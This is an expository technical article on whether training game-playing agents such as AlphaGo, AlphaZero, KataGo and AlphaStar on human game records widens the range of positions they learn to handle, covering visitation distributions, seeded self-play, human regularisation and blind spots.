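# Whether pretraining on human games broadens the positions that self-play agents learn to handle

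## What does it mean for human games to broaden an agent's coverage?

Programs that play Go or chess learn from large archives of professional and amateur human games, from self-play, in which the program plays both sides, or from both. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, started from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and, according to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020), overtook AlphaGo after three days of training.

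An agent that learns from its own games is usually strongest in the positions those games reach, and it can be surprisingly weak in others. A blind spot is a class of positions that an otherwise strong agent badly misjudges. Human games might fix blind spots because people play differently from machines, but this depends on which positions people actually reach and how training uses the game records.

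### Policy, value, search and the self-play loop

A position, or state, consists of the board at one moment, the side to move, and any history the rules need. A policy, written π, gives each legal move a probability. In modern programs, a neural network computes the policy. A value network estimates who will win from a position. Often a single network has both policy and value outputs.

Neither output is reliable enough alone, so the program looks ahead through possible continuations, which is tree search. At each step down the tree it follows the move c with the highest score. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the formula for KataGo, a strong open-source Go program:

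score(c) = V(c) + k · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average value found so far beneath move c, P(c) is the policy's probability for it, N(c) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total over all moves, and k is a constant. The search favors a move if its average value is high, or if the policy gives it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it. A move with a tiny P(c) may get almost no visits. Search effort is usually measured in visits per move.

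In the self-play loop, the agent plays games against itself, using this search to choose each move. It stores the positions, the move probabilities from the search, and the final results. The network then trains on samples of this data to bring its policy output closer to the search's move probabilities and its value output closer to the final results. The improved network plays the next round of games. According to Plaat, each round in AlphaGo Zero consisted of 25,000 games with 1,600 search steps per move, and training drew on the latest 500,000 games.

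Designers add randomness so that the games differ. KataGo uses a mix of 25% noise and 75% policy at the root of each search. AlphaZero, which applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi as well as Go, also picks its opening moves at random, in proportion to their visits in the search, and then plays the most-visited move for the rest of the game. The random phase can be short. When Trudeau and Bowling (2023) tuned AlphaZero for 9×9 Go in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, the best setting randomized only the first two moves.

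Since mid-2020, some of KataGo's self-play training games have started from human and other outside positions, so it is no longer the pure self-play agent people often call it. The runs in Wu's paper were pure self-play.

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, normally 19×19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, then removes it from the board. Life and death is the question of whether a group can escape capture against the opponent's best play. Joseki are standard corner sequences that serious players memorize. In a handicap game, the weaker player begins with extra stones on the board. A cyclic group is a connected chain that closes into a ring. Many strong programs misjudge whether the opponent can capture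 a large cyclic group, and this weakness led to the wins over top programs that Pelrine collected in *Human games*.

### Coverage

State coverage means which positions the training data contains, and how often. The standard notation comes from work on imitation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write d_π^t for the distribution of states at step t when policy π has made all the choices before it. Averaging over T steps gives the visitation distribution:

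d_π(s) = (1/T) · Σ d_π^t(s), summed over t = 1, …, T

For a self-play agent, d_π(s) is roughly the share of training positions equal to s, because the loop trains on what it plays. (Only roughly: the store mixes games by several recent versions of the agent, and KataGo in Wu's paper kept only the quarter or so of turns that got a full search.)

Both sides have to play the moves that lead to a position, so how often it appears in self-play depends on the product of those moves' probabilities. If a formation needs three particular moves, and the agent plays each of them one time in a hundred, it appears in about one game in a million. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run of 4.9 million games would have included it about five times, and its store of 500,000 games would usually have held no example. Volunteers for KataGo's public training run had uploaded about 93.4 million training games by April 2026,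 which would include the formation about 93 times in more than five years. The value network learns little from each example, since a whole game yields a single win or loss.

Self-play training can miss a position because the agent never reaches it, or because the agent reaches it too rarely for the network to learn from it. Either way, the agent may misjudge the position. More games or heavier weighting will help with a rare position, but not with one that the policy has ruled out. A human archive may also contain too few examples of a position for the network to learn from.

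Average playing strength can hide gaps in an agent's coverage, because an agent that plays opponents like itself seldom visits them. A hostile opponent has no reason to stay within d_π. Researchers therefore use adversaries, which are agents trained only to beat one fixed opponent, called the victim. Exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent gains against an agent than it would if both sides played perfectly.

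There is some direct evidence that wider coverage improves judgement. Trudeau and Bowling changed AlphaZero so that many self-play games began from positions stored during earlier ones. The new agents visited more distinct positions in total, especially deep in the game. Their value networks also had smaller errors in 9×9 Go (0.214 to 0.241, compared with AlphaZero's 0.293), even though the errors were measured on games that began from the empty board, the only start AlphaZero trained on. Wider coverage may not be the only cause, because games that start partway through are shorter, so the new agents also learned from about twice as many finished games per training step.

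More variety does not always help. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, continued training a 9×9 Go agent that was already strong. Restarting games from uniformly chosen stored positions gave no improvement. Restarting from positions where the agent's estimates had differed most from the results raised its win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%. Late in training, the agent already handles most stored positions and needs practice on the few it gets wrong.

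### Exact positions and kinds of position

Taken literally, d_π(s) is zero for nearly every position of interest. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that, in professional Go games from 1950 to 2021, 99% of opening sequences had not appeared in earlier games by move 21. Different sequences can lead to the same board, so this somewhat overstates how fast positions become new. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) counted both boards and sequences in chess. Of the positions in 10,000 held-out human games, 22.5% also occurred among 680 million training positions, starting positions included, and 17.2% had been reached by the same moves. Matches are rarer in the middle of the game. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) found that virtually no position between moves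 20 and 50 of its chess-playing language model's evaluation games had appeared in training.

Strong agents still play well in such positions, so their networks must generalise from similar ones. It is therefore more useful to measure coverage for a kind of position K, as the sum of d_π(s) over all positions s in K. A human archive broadens coverage if it raises this sum for kinds of position the agent would otherwise rarely meet. Adding a million new positions of a familiar kind broadens coverage little.

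K is hard to choose. A Go player groups positions by shape and by life and death, but a network may not group them the same way. Two positions that look alike to a person may be far apart for the network, and then examples of one will not correct its evaluation of the other. Counts of distinct positions, such as Trudeau and Bowling's, avoid this problem because they don't group positions at all, but for the same reason they cannot show whether a particular gap in coverage has closed.

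### Three ways to use human games

Training can use human games to set the initial weights, to keep pulling the agent towards human play, or to supply starting positions. These uses affect d_π quite differently, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

In human pretraining, the network first learns to predict the moves in human records, then begins self-play from the resulting weights. This could shift d_π towards human positions at the outset, but nothing keeps it there during self-play. Even the initial shift is imperfect, because a network that imitates human play drifts away from the positions humans reach. Ross and colleagues explain that one mistake can take an imitator into situations its teachers never demonstrated, where it makes further mistakes. If it errs with probability ε on the teachers' own positions, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With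 ε at one in a thousand and 200 moves, that worst case is 40 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if mistakes did not compound. This drift is a defect in an agent meant to imitate, but its effect on coverage is ambiguous because the unfamiliar positions might be useful ones.

Human regularisation penalises an agent throughout training for departing from human play. This could keep part of d_π near human positions for as long as the penalty is large enough to affect the agent's play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes the method for Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, in a version where players cannot talk to each other. The agent maximises its expected result minus λ · D_KL(π ‖ τ), where τ is an "anchor" policy learned from people, D_KL measures how far π has moved from τ, and λ sets how heavily that difference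 is penalised. The same penalty can also be applied during search. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), a Diplomacy agent with λ at 0.1 predicted human moves as accurately as the anchor did and scored much higher.

The form of the penalty affects coverage because regularisation can preserve both the variety in human play and its gaps. At a single decision where move a has value Q(a), the best compromise gives each move a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). A move that people play therefore always keeps some probability, though a bad one can become very rare. But a move that people never play has τ(a) = 0, so it gets probability zero however good it is.

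Seeded self-play begins some games from chosen positions instead of the normal start. This could add those positions to d_π even if the policy would never have reached them, and the agent doesn't have to copy any human moves. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), a version of AlphaZero started half its chess games from puzzle positions without receiving the solutions. Seeds don't have to come from people either. The program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) starts half its games after zero to eight random moves and the other half mostly from positions in its own earlier games. If an agent improves after training from human seeds, the improvement may therefore come from seeding in general rather than from the use of human positions, and only a comparison with other seeds can distinguish the two.

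### Two rival hypotheses

People may reach positions that self-play abandons. Once a self-play agent rates a line as inferior, it stops playing it, and the positions that follow gradually disappear from its data. People are less consistent. They follow joseki that have gone out of fashion, make mistakes that no strong program would make, give each other handicaps and compose problems. Similarly, KataGo's developers report that outside data brought mild benefits against some opponents and noticeable ones when users analyse situations that occur in human games but not in self-play.

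Before that, Jane Street, the trading firm where KataGo began, had tried the idea on a single position. Its *Updates and a New Run* describes a week of training on the 120th problem of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Earlier programs had failed on the problem's strange shapes. About 70% of the self-play games started from the problem, most of those from variations in human solutions or in KataGo's own preferred lines. The training gave KataGo no human judgments of moves. KataGo rediscovered one of the oddest moves that human analysts had found and proposed several new ones. Its developers call the run informal, and they did not try training from the problem's first position alone, so how much the human variations contributed is unknown.

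The other hypothesis is that people avoid the same positions as self-play agents, so human games leave the same gaps. People and programs both play to win, so positions that arise only when both sides do something pointless will be scarce in the games of either. *Giraffe*, a chess engine that learned its own evaluation, faced a mild form of this problem. It needed training on very unequal positions, and *Giraffe* (2015) notes that grandmaster games contain few of them. The missing variety came instead from applying random legal moves to 5 million positions from computer games, which produced about 175 million positions.

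In both Go and chess, the two hypotheses can hold for different kinds of position. We can test a given kind by comparing how often it occurs in human games and in self-play. The first hypothesis is right if it occurs much more often in human games, and the second is right if it almost never occurs in either. The first plausibly holds for handicap positions, and the second may hold for large cyclic groups.

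The answer may also depend on who played the games in the archive and when. Amateurs blunder into positions that professionals avoid. Professional play has changed since AlphaGo. Shin and colleagues found that after 2016, professionals left known sequences earlier and chose better moves, as measured by KataGo. Their newer games are more novel relative to older human games, but they may well resemble self-play more than the older games do.

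## What did AlphaGo take from human games, and what changed without them?

AlphaGo learned from the games of strong amateurs. Its main archive held 160,000 games played online on the KGS Go Server between players ranked 6 to 9 dan. About 57,000 of these (35.4%) were handicap games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how DeepMind used the archive to help train a program that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. The version that played Lee Sedol five months later had larger networks, and its value network was trained somewhat differently.

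### Two policies from one archive

The KGS games supplied 29.4 million positions, each with the move the human chose. DeepMind set aside the first million for testing and trained a 13-layer policy network on the rest, along with rotated and reflected copies. On the test positions, the move the network rated most likely matched the human's 57.0% of the time. The best earlier result from another group was 44.4%.

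DeepMind also trained a much cruder "rollout" policy to play positions out to the end quickly. It learned from 8 million positions from another server, Tygem. It matched the human move only 24.2% of the time, but chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the full network took 3 milliseconds.

DeepMind then copied the weights of the human-trained network into a second network and trained the copy by self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made the copy's moves in a game more likely if it won and less likely if it lost. DeepMind varied the opponents to reduce the risk of the copy overfitting to its current way of playing. After a day of training and about 1.28 million games, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the network it started from. Without any search, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. The best previous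 network trained only on human moves had won 11%.

The copying is human pretraining as defined earlier. But DeepMind also kept the original human-trained network, and AlphaGo went on using both.

### The value network and its 30 million games

DeepMind first tried to train the value network on the KGS games and their results. The mean squared error of its predictions was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on the test games, because the network had memorised who won each game instead of learning to judge positions. Silver and colleagues attribute this to how similar the positions within a game are. The 29.4 million positions came from only 160,000 games, and successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result.

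To reduce overfitting, the AlphaGo team generated 30 million new self-play games and took one position from each. The network's error was then 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing, so the gap that indicates overfitting had nearly vanished. The earlier test error of 0.37 came from a different kind of game, so comparing it with 0.234 doesn't show exactly how much the network's judgement improved.

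Human games can teach a network to evaluate positions. In 2016, when DeepMind trained a value network on the KGS games, the test error was nearly double the training error. A year later, DeepMind used the KGS games to train a single network with both policy and value outputs, and gave the value error one hundredth of its usual weight. The test error was then only about 5% higher than the training error. But if a rare formation appears in 50 games, the network still has only 50 game results to learn from, however many positions those games contain.

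The 30 million games were unusual, and the way DeepMind made them matters more for coverage than the overfitting does. Each game went as follows:

1. The program picked a number U at random between 1 and 450.
2. The human-trained policy played both sides for the first U − 1 moves.
3. The program then played one legal move completely at random.
4. The policy improved by self-play took over both sides and finished the game.
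5. The training set received a single position, the one just after the random move, together with the final result.

The human-trained policy thus largely determined which positions the value network saw, and the self-play policy determined what that network learned about them. This resembles seeded self-play more than pretraining, although the starting positions came from a network that imitates people, not from human game records. Such a network drifts away from human positions, but that was not necessarily a drawback here, because Silver and colleagues wanted a diverse training set and chose noisier play early in each game to get one.

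The random move put every stored position one move away from the game the policy would have played. About one game in 450, or some 67,000 games, had U = 1 and so opened with the random move. Each of the 361 possible first moves, including ones that no serious player would consider, therefore began at least 185 or so games. But if a position requires several strange moves, the human-trained policy has to play all but one of them. A large cyclic group needs many stones, so the random move would help only if the policy had already built most of the ring.

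The value network was trained for one setting of komi, the points that compensate White for moving second, and the procedure for generating its training games included no handicap stones. The archive's many handicap games therefore shaped the policy networks directly but the value network only indirectly. AlphaGo still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi when it gave them four handicap stones. These were much weaker programs, so AlphaGo may have won despite misjudging some positions. But the results suggest that a network can handle a kind of position missing from its training games if it has learned from similar ones.

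### Why the weaker policy guided search better

AlphaGo's search uses a policy network to suggest which moves to examine. AlphaGo played better when this network was trained only on human games than when it was further trained by self-play, although the self-play version won over 80% of games against the human-trained one. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", while self-play training pushes the network towards the single best move.

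Diversity would help because the search formula makes a move's bonus proportional to its policy probability. If the right move looks odd but the policy gives it 5% rather than 0.1%, its bonus is 50 times as large, and the search is far more likely to try it before time runs out. So a policy that guides a search, unlike one that plays alone, doesn't have to rank the best move first, as long as it gives that move a reasonable probability.

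The explanation is plausible, but Silver and colleagues did not test it, for instance by flattening the self-play policy's probabilities and trying it again. The difference may also come more from the training method than from the human games. AlphaGo's self-play reinforced winning moves and gave the network no reason to keep alternatives, whereas AlphaGo Zero's policy learns to match how its search divides visits among moves, which can preserve some of the spread. The advantage that human games gave in 2016 may therefore not carry over to later self-play agents.

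A diverse set of candidate moves also doesn't guarantee broad coverage of positions. The human-trained policy spread its probability over more moves in the positions it was given, but it could still give almost none to the moves that lead to positions the agent handles badly.

For evaluating positions, however, AlphaGo did better with a value network trained on games by the self-play policy than with one trained on games by the human-trained policy. Human data still affected evaluation through the rollout policy. AlphaGo gave equal weight to the value network's estimate and the result of a fast playout by the rollout policy. In DeepMind's internal tournament, the full program was rated 2,890, compared with 2,177 without the playouts. (A 230-point advantage corresponds to a 79% chance of winning.) Two of AlphaGo's three main components, the policy that guided search and the rollout policy,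 learned only from human games.

### AlphaGo Zero without the archive

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and replaced all of these parts with one network and the self-play loop described earlier. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the best version so far played every training game against itself, and a new version replaced it only after winning more than 55% of 400 test games. AlphaGo Zero no longer had a pool of earlier opponents or a human-trained policy to choose positions, so variety came only from noise in the search and a 30-move random opening phase like AlphaZero's.

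To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that were clearly lost, except in a tenth of games, which it always played to the end. This may also have narrowed its training data, because there were fewer positions in which one side was hopelessly behind than if every game had been played out. In more than a third of the games in the KGS archive, by contrast, one side started far ahead on the board.

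To compare self-play with human data, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design on the KGS games. It then tested both networks on professional games from another collection, GoKifu, which neither had trained on. The table also includes a larger self-play network, which had 40 blocks of layers instead of 20 and trained for 40 days.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
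|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network predicted human moves better, as expected, since it was trained to do so. More surprisingly, AlphaGo Zero agreed with professionals about half the time without ever having seen a human game. Agreement was slightly higher for the larger AlphaGo Zero network, even though it played much better. So, in the positions professionals reach, AlphaGo Zero's choices did not move steadily further from human ones as it got stronger.

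This is weak evidence about which positions AlphaGo Zero reached in its own games. Two players can agree on most positions they are shown and still spend nearly all their games in different ones. If AlphaGo Zero agreed with professionals half the time at each move, independently of earlier moves, it would follow ten professional moves in a row about once in 1,000 attempts.

The errors in predicting the winner are more direct evidence about blind spots, because they measure how well a self-play network judges positions from human games. The self-play network did better, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207 for the human-trained network. (The manuscript's main text has the human-trained network ahead on this measure, which contradicts the figures in its table.) If self-play had left AlphaGo Zero generally poor at judging the positions professionals reach, its error should have been higher.

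That is evidence against the broadest version of the worry, but the comparison favours self-play. The human-trained network learned from amateur games and was then tested on professional ones. Its training also gave the value error only a hundredth of the usual weight, to prevent overfitting, and used far fewer games than AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million. The measure is imperfect too, because who wins a human game depends partly on mistakes made after the position being judged. This could be why the larger self-play network, though much stronger, did no better than the smaller one. An average over professional games would also barely change if the network completely misjudged a kind of position that appears in one game in 10,000.

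The human-trained network was stronger at first, but the self-play agent overtook it within 24 hours. This fits Plaat's conclusion that self-play learns faster than training from a database. However, the human-trained network learned only by imitation and never played against itself, so the experiment doesn't show how human pretraining followed by self-play would have compared with self-play alone.

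### Which human joseki survived

Silver and colleagues picked five joseki (corner sequences) that are common in professional play and looked for them in AlphaGo Zero's training games. All five appeared, including the "small avalanche" and the "knight's move pincer". In a sense, AlphaGo Zero did rediscover human knowledge, and people often cite this result as proof. But the date given for each joseki marks only the first time it occurred in millions of games, which doesn't show that AlphaGo Zero got much practice with it.

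None of the five joseki ever exceeded a plotted frequency of about 4 in 1,000, and the rarest stayed below about 2.5 in 100,000. If these are frequencies per game, the rarest appeared in at most a dozen or so of the 500,000 games that AlphaGo Zero trained on at any one time, so its value network would have had few results from which to learn about a joseki that a professional might study for years.

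The corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero played most often also changed as it trained. After 10 hours, the most frequent was a weak one. After 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point three lines from each edge. Professionals often play this sequence too, but AlphaGo Zero later played a new variation more often. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that the program had learned to prefer a whole series of previously unknown variations on joseki, the standard corner sequences.

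AlphaGo Zero therefore found the human sequences through self-play, then came to favor other moves over at least one of them. This supports the idea that human games keep reaching positions that become rare in self-play, at least in the corners during the opening. It does not show that AlphaGo Zero handled the older joseki badly. The program may have played them rarely because it evaluated them accurately enough to find better moves, and its search could still work out many replies during a game.

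Human beginners learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. A ladder is a chase in which one group runs diagonally across the board while the opponent keeps threatening to capture it. The 2016 program did not have to learn ladders, because its designers built in a calculation of whether a ladder would work and gave the networks the result. AlphaGo therefore got some of its human knowledge from its programmers rather than from game records.

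### AlphaZero and the human openings

AlphaZero simplified AlphaGo Zero's training by using one continuously updated network to generate all the games. A new version no longer had to win a test match before it could replace the old one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that in chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training.

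They also ran the experiment that comes closest, in these papers, to testing coverage. AlphaZero played a 100-game match against Stockfish from each of the 12 most popular human chess openings, each with more than 100,000 games in an online database. It won every match. A later summary, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), describes matches from common human openings as a way to verify the program's robustness.

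But AlphaZero had already played all 12 openings frequently in self-play. The matches therefore started from familiar positions and show mainly that AlphaZero didn't depend on one favourite opening. Tests from openings that it rarely played would have revealed more about its coverage. The 2018 evaluation partly addressed this with a match, which AlphaZero also won, from the starting positions of the 2016 computer chess championship. Stockfish was also trying to win by playing good chess, which rarely leads to the positions that a strong program handles worst.

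At the start of AlphaZero's training, all first moves were about equally likely, and the range then narrowed. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) dates its rapid adoption of the basic openings to between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. By contrast, according to *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, an article on the study, human players in the earliest recorded games nearly always opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves became popular over the following centuries. A historical archive therefore preserves a variety of openings that a mature self-play agent has mostly stopped playing. AlphaZero's early games were also varied, but the play was near beginner level, and newer games gradually replaced them in the training data.

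### Strength is not exploitability

Nearly all the comparisons above measure how often a program won or how well it predicted human games. None measures how many kinds of position a program met in training. These papers also don't report training an adversary against AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, which is how one would estimate their exploitability.

Ratings are a poor substitute because they depend on the opponents. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when they calculated the AlphaGo Zero ratings, since the ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high "due to self-play bias". They also report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the catastrophic forgetting that earlier work had led them to expect. But their evidence is a rating curve, which would have looked the same if AlphaGo Zero had forgotten how to handle a position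 that its opponents never produced.

Human opponents occasionally beat AlphaGo. Fan Hui won two of five informal games, and Lee Sedol won game four of his match. Neither could search for a weakness over thousands of games, as an adversary can.

### Does human data only hold an agent back?

DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero encouraged the view that human data is mainly a limitation. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the new method is more powerful because it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". AlphaGo Zero had just won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that defeated Lee Sedol.

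That score is weaker evidence than it seems, because AlphaGo Zero also had a much better network design. Silver and colleagues measured the design's effect separately by training old and new designs on the same set of self-play games. Changing the type of layers added over 600 rating points, and combining the policy and value networks added around 600 more. On the usual rating scale, a 1,200-point lead means winning about 999 games in 1,000. The better design alone might have been enough for a score close to 100–0, regardless of the programs' starting data. Silver and Hassabis credit the program's power and efficiency mostly to the change of algorithm.

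AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same network design, search and self-play method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from weights trained on human games. The largest AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. The human start may have hurt Master, and this result is the best evidence in these papers that it can. But Master also kept AlphaGo's hand-designed inputs and fast playouts, so the human start was not the only difference, and there was only one program of each kind.

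Other results from the same work show that human data can also help. In 2016, the human-trained policy guided search better than the stronger self-play policy did. Master started from human weights and still surpassed human play after further training, beating top professionals 60–0 online. The clearest limitation was in the network that imitated people and then stopped learning. An agent that treats human moves as the right answers will inherit human errors, but this is much less of a problem if people supply only the starting weights or the positions, and self-play determines which moves are good.

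The argument is also about strength, and a weaker agent can handle a wider range of positions. Suppose that Master lost to AlphaGo Zero because it was first trained on human games. It might still have judged old joseki or handicap positions more accurately, but a match between the two would not have shown this, because neither program would normally play into such positions. To find out, DeepMind would have had to train AlphaGo Zero twice, changing only the initial weights, and test both agents on such positions directly. None of the papers reports this experiment.

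## Does the human influence last through self-play?

Human pretraining determines which positions an agent meets in its first round of self-play. Later positions come from the current policy, which training has already moved away from the human one, and the earliest games eventually drop out of the replay buffer. Pretraining alone therefore widens coverage only temporarily. Human positions stay in the data only if something else in the training keeps producing them.

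### How quickly a human line disappears

Suppose a human-trained policy enters line B in 20% of its games, and each round of self-play has 100,000 games. The first round contains 20,000 games with B. If each round of training halves the odds of B, they fall from 1:4 to 1:4,096 after ten rounds, and only about 24 games in the next round enter the line. If the designers instead start 5% of the games in B, at least 5,000 games contain it in every round, however rarely the policy would choose it.

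| Rounds of training | Games entering B | Games with B in the latest five rounds | Games started in B, with 5% seeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 5,882 | 36,993 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 775 | 22,336 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 24 | 755 | 5,000 |

Storing recent games delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. If the store holds five rounds, the network can still learn from about 22,000 games with B after five rounds of training, when the policy has almost stopped playing the line. After ten rounds, B appears in 755 of the 500,000 stored games.

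The halving is an assumption, but the search formula given earlier shows when it would happen. The search always tries the move with the highest score, so after many visits the scores of the moves it is still trying are about equal. Suppose that B competes with a single better move A, and that B's value is lower by δ. If n is each move's share of the visits, equal scores require

P(B)/n(B) − P(A)/n(A) = δ · √N / k

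When B is rare, A has nearly all the probability and nearly all the visits, so P(A)/n(A) is close to 1. This gives

n(B) ≈ P(B) / (1 + δ · √N / k)

Training moves the policy towards these visit shares, so the next round divides B's share again. With AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 search steps, k = 1, and values from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, δ = 0.025 is enough to halve the share each round. That is a difference of 1.25 percentage points in the chance of winning. A longer search shrinks B's share faster. The calculation ignores noise and assumes that the network copies the search exactly, so it gives only a rough estimate of the speed.

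Later in the game, B can disappear from play as early as the first round. AlphaGo Zero stopped randomising its choices after 30 moves, so it would rarely play a move that gets 20% of the visits at move 50.

Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, study this kind of seeding. Their method draws the start of each training game from the mixture

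(1 − β) · d₀ + β · d_D

where d₀ is the game's normal start and d_D picks a recorded position at random. In the example above, β is 0.05. Because β stays fixed, the share of seeded games doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. However, seeding guarantees only where a game starts, and the current policy still chooses everything that follows. Lanier and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, so their results don't show whether human records contain the right positions.

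### What slows the loss

Exploration noise can keep a line of play in the training games, at least if reaching it takes only one unusual move. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the agents pick at random from 50 candidate moves on 10% of their self-play turns, and more often on the first two turns. Each candidate therefore has at least a 0.2% chance of being played. At that rate, a line that needs one such move would appear in about 200 of 100,000 games on average, but a line that needs two would appear in only about 0.4. The candidates also come from a network that self-play keeps updating, so noise can't bring back a move that has dropped off the list.

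Lines of equal value may not fade at all. If δ is zero in the formula above, the search gives B the same share of visits that the policy gave it, so training does not systematically change that share. A human habit that is as good as the alternatives could then survive for a long time. This helps coverage if people spread their play over several equally good lines, but it preserves a narrow habit if they nearly always choose one of them.

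An agent can also settle into a local optimum near human play, where every small change makes it weaker. In StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build armies and fight in real time, an agent that knows how to fight with ground units will play worse when it first builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Training then discourages aircraft before the agent can learn. In such a case the human starting point has a lasting effect, but the agent keeps the gaps in human play along with the human strategies.

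### AlphaStar's lasting use of human games

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 agent for StarCraft II, had to choose among roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and could see only part of its opponent's army. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues considered random exploration highly unlikely to discover how to build and use aircraft, which takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. They used human games to keep such strategies in training.

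First, the designers trained a network to predict the actions in recorded human games and used its weights as the starting point for every agent. During reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from wins and losses, it received a penalty, called human regularisation, whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the human-trained network. The designers also gave the agent summaries of strategies from human games, such as a build order (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units). In some training games, they rewarded it for following the given strategy.

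The build orders work partly like seeds. In a training game with a build order, the human records determine which strategy the agent should attempt, even if that strategy would normally lose. An agent that has stopped choosing aircraft by itself can therefore still practice using them. But a build order only rewards the agent for reaching a position instead of starting it there, so a weak enough player might never reach it.

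AlphaStar's opponents also brought back human-like play. It trained in a "league" that, according to DeepMind (2019), began only with agents trained on human games. The league's main agents played against themselves and past agents, and were matched more often with opponents that often beat them. The league also included exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses in the other agents. The designers periodically reset the exploiters, in some cases to the original human-trained weights, so agents that started from human play kept entering the league long after the main agents' own play had changed.

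Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of human data by adding one use of it at a time. They tested on one map, with both players using Protoss, one of the game's three races, and trained the agents less than the full AlphaStar. The ratings come from games against a fixed group of test agents.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
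| Human starting weights, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus build orders and similar statistics | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0 and the game's built-in "Very Easy" bot is rated 418, so the agent trained without human data had hardly learned to play. Self-play in Go and chess doesn't have this problem, so the first row is better evidence about how hard StarCraft is to explore than about human data in general.

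The later rows are more direct evidence of whether starting from human play is enough. Reinforcement learning from human weights added only 84 points to imitation. The penalty, which kept pulling the policy toward human play, added another 380, equivalent to winning about 90% of games against the version without it. This fits the idea that human strategies fade without the penalty, but the ratings can't rule out that the penalty helped in other ways, such as by preventing sudden harmful changes to the policy.

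Two other tests come closer to measuring coverage. In the first, the AlphaStar team trained a set of agents to follow particular human strategies and kept them out of the league. As training went on, the main agents beat a growing share of them. This is evidence of wider competence, but the test followed a single league over time, and the league's opponents were also becoming more varied. Because the held-out agents all followed human strategies, the test could not reveal weaknesses in positions that people avoid.

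The second test measured forgetting as an agent's worst win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. Agents that trained only against themselves averaged 46%, compared with 69% to 71% for agents that also trained against past versions. Yet the pure self-play agent was almost as strong overall, with a rating of 1,519 against 1,540 for the best of the others. So an agent can lose its ability to handle earlier styles of play with very little effect on its rating. If it learned to handle a human strategy during pretraining, it may forget how during self-play.

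The full AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players, and it received no build orders during its rated matches. Vinyals and colleagues note that it played anonymously and that this evaluation did not directly measure how well opponents could exploit it if they played it repeatedly.

### A human start drifts in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. To succeed, a unit often needs support from another unit, sometimes one that belongs to another player, and the two orders must match exactly. In the version without talking, players have to signal their intentions through their moves.

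Diplomacy differs from two-player zero-sum games like Go and chess, even though its players' scores always add up to the same total. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that players must form alliances, so what is good for one player can also be good for another. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. Diplomacy has no such guarantee, because an agent can play well by its own group's conventions and badly among players with different ones. A poor result against people may therefore come from mismatched conventions instead of misjudged positions.

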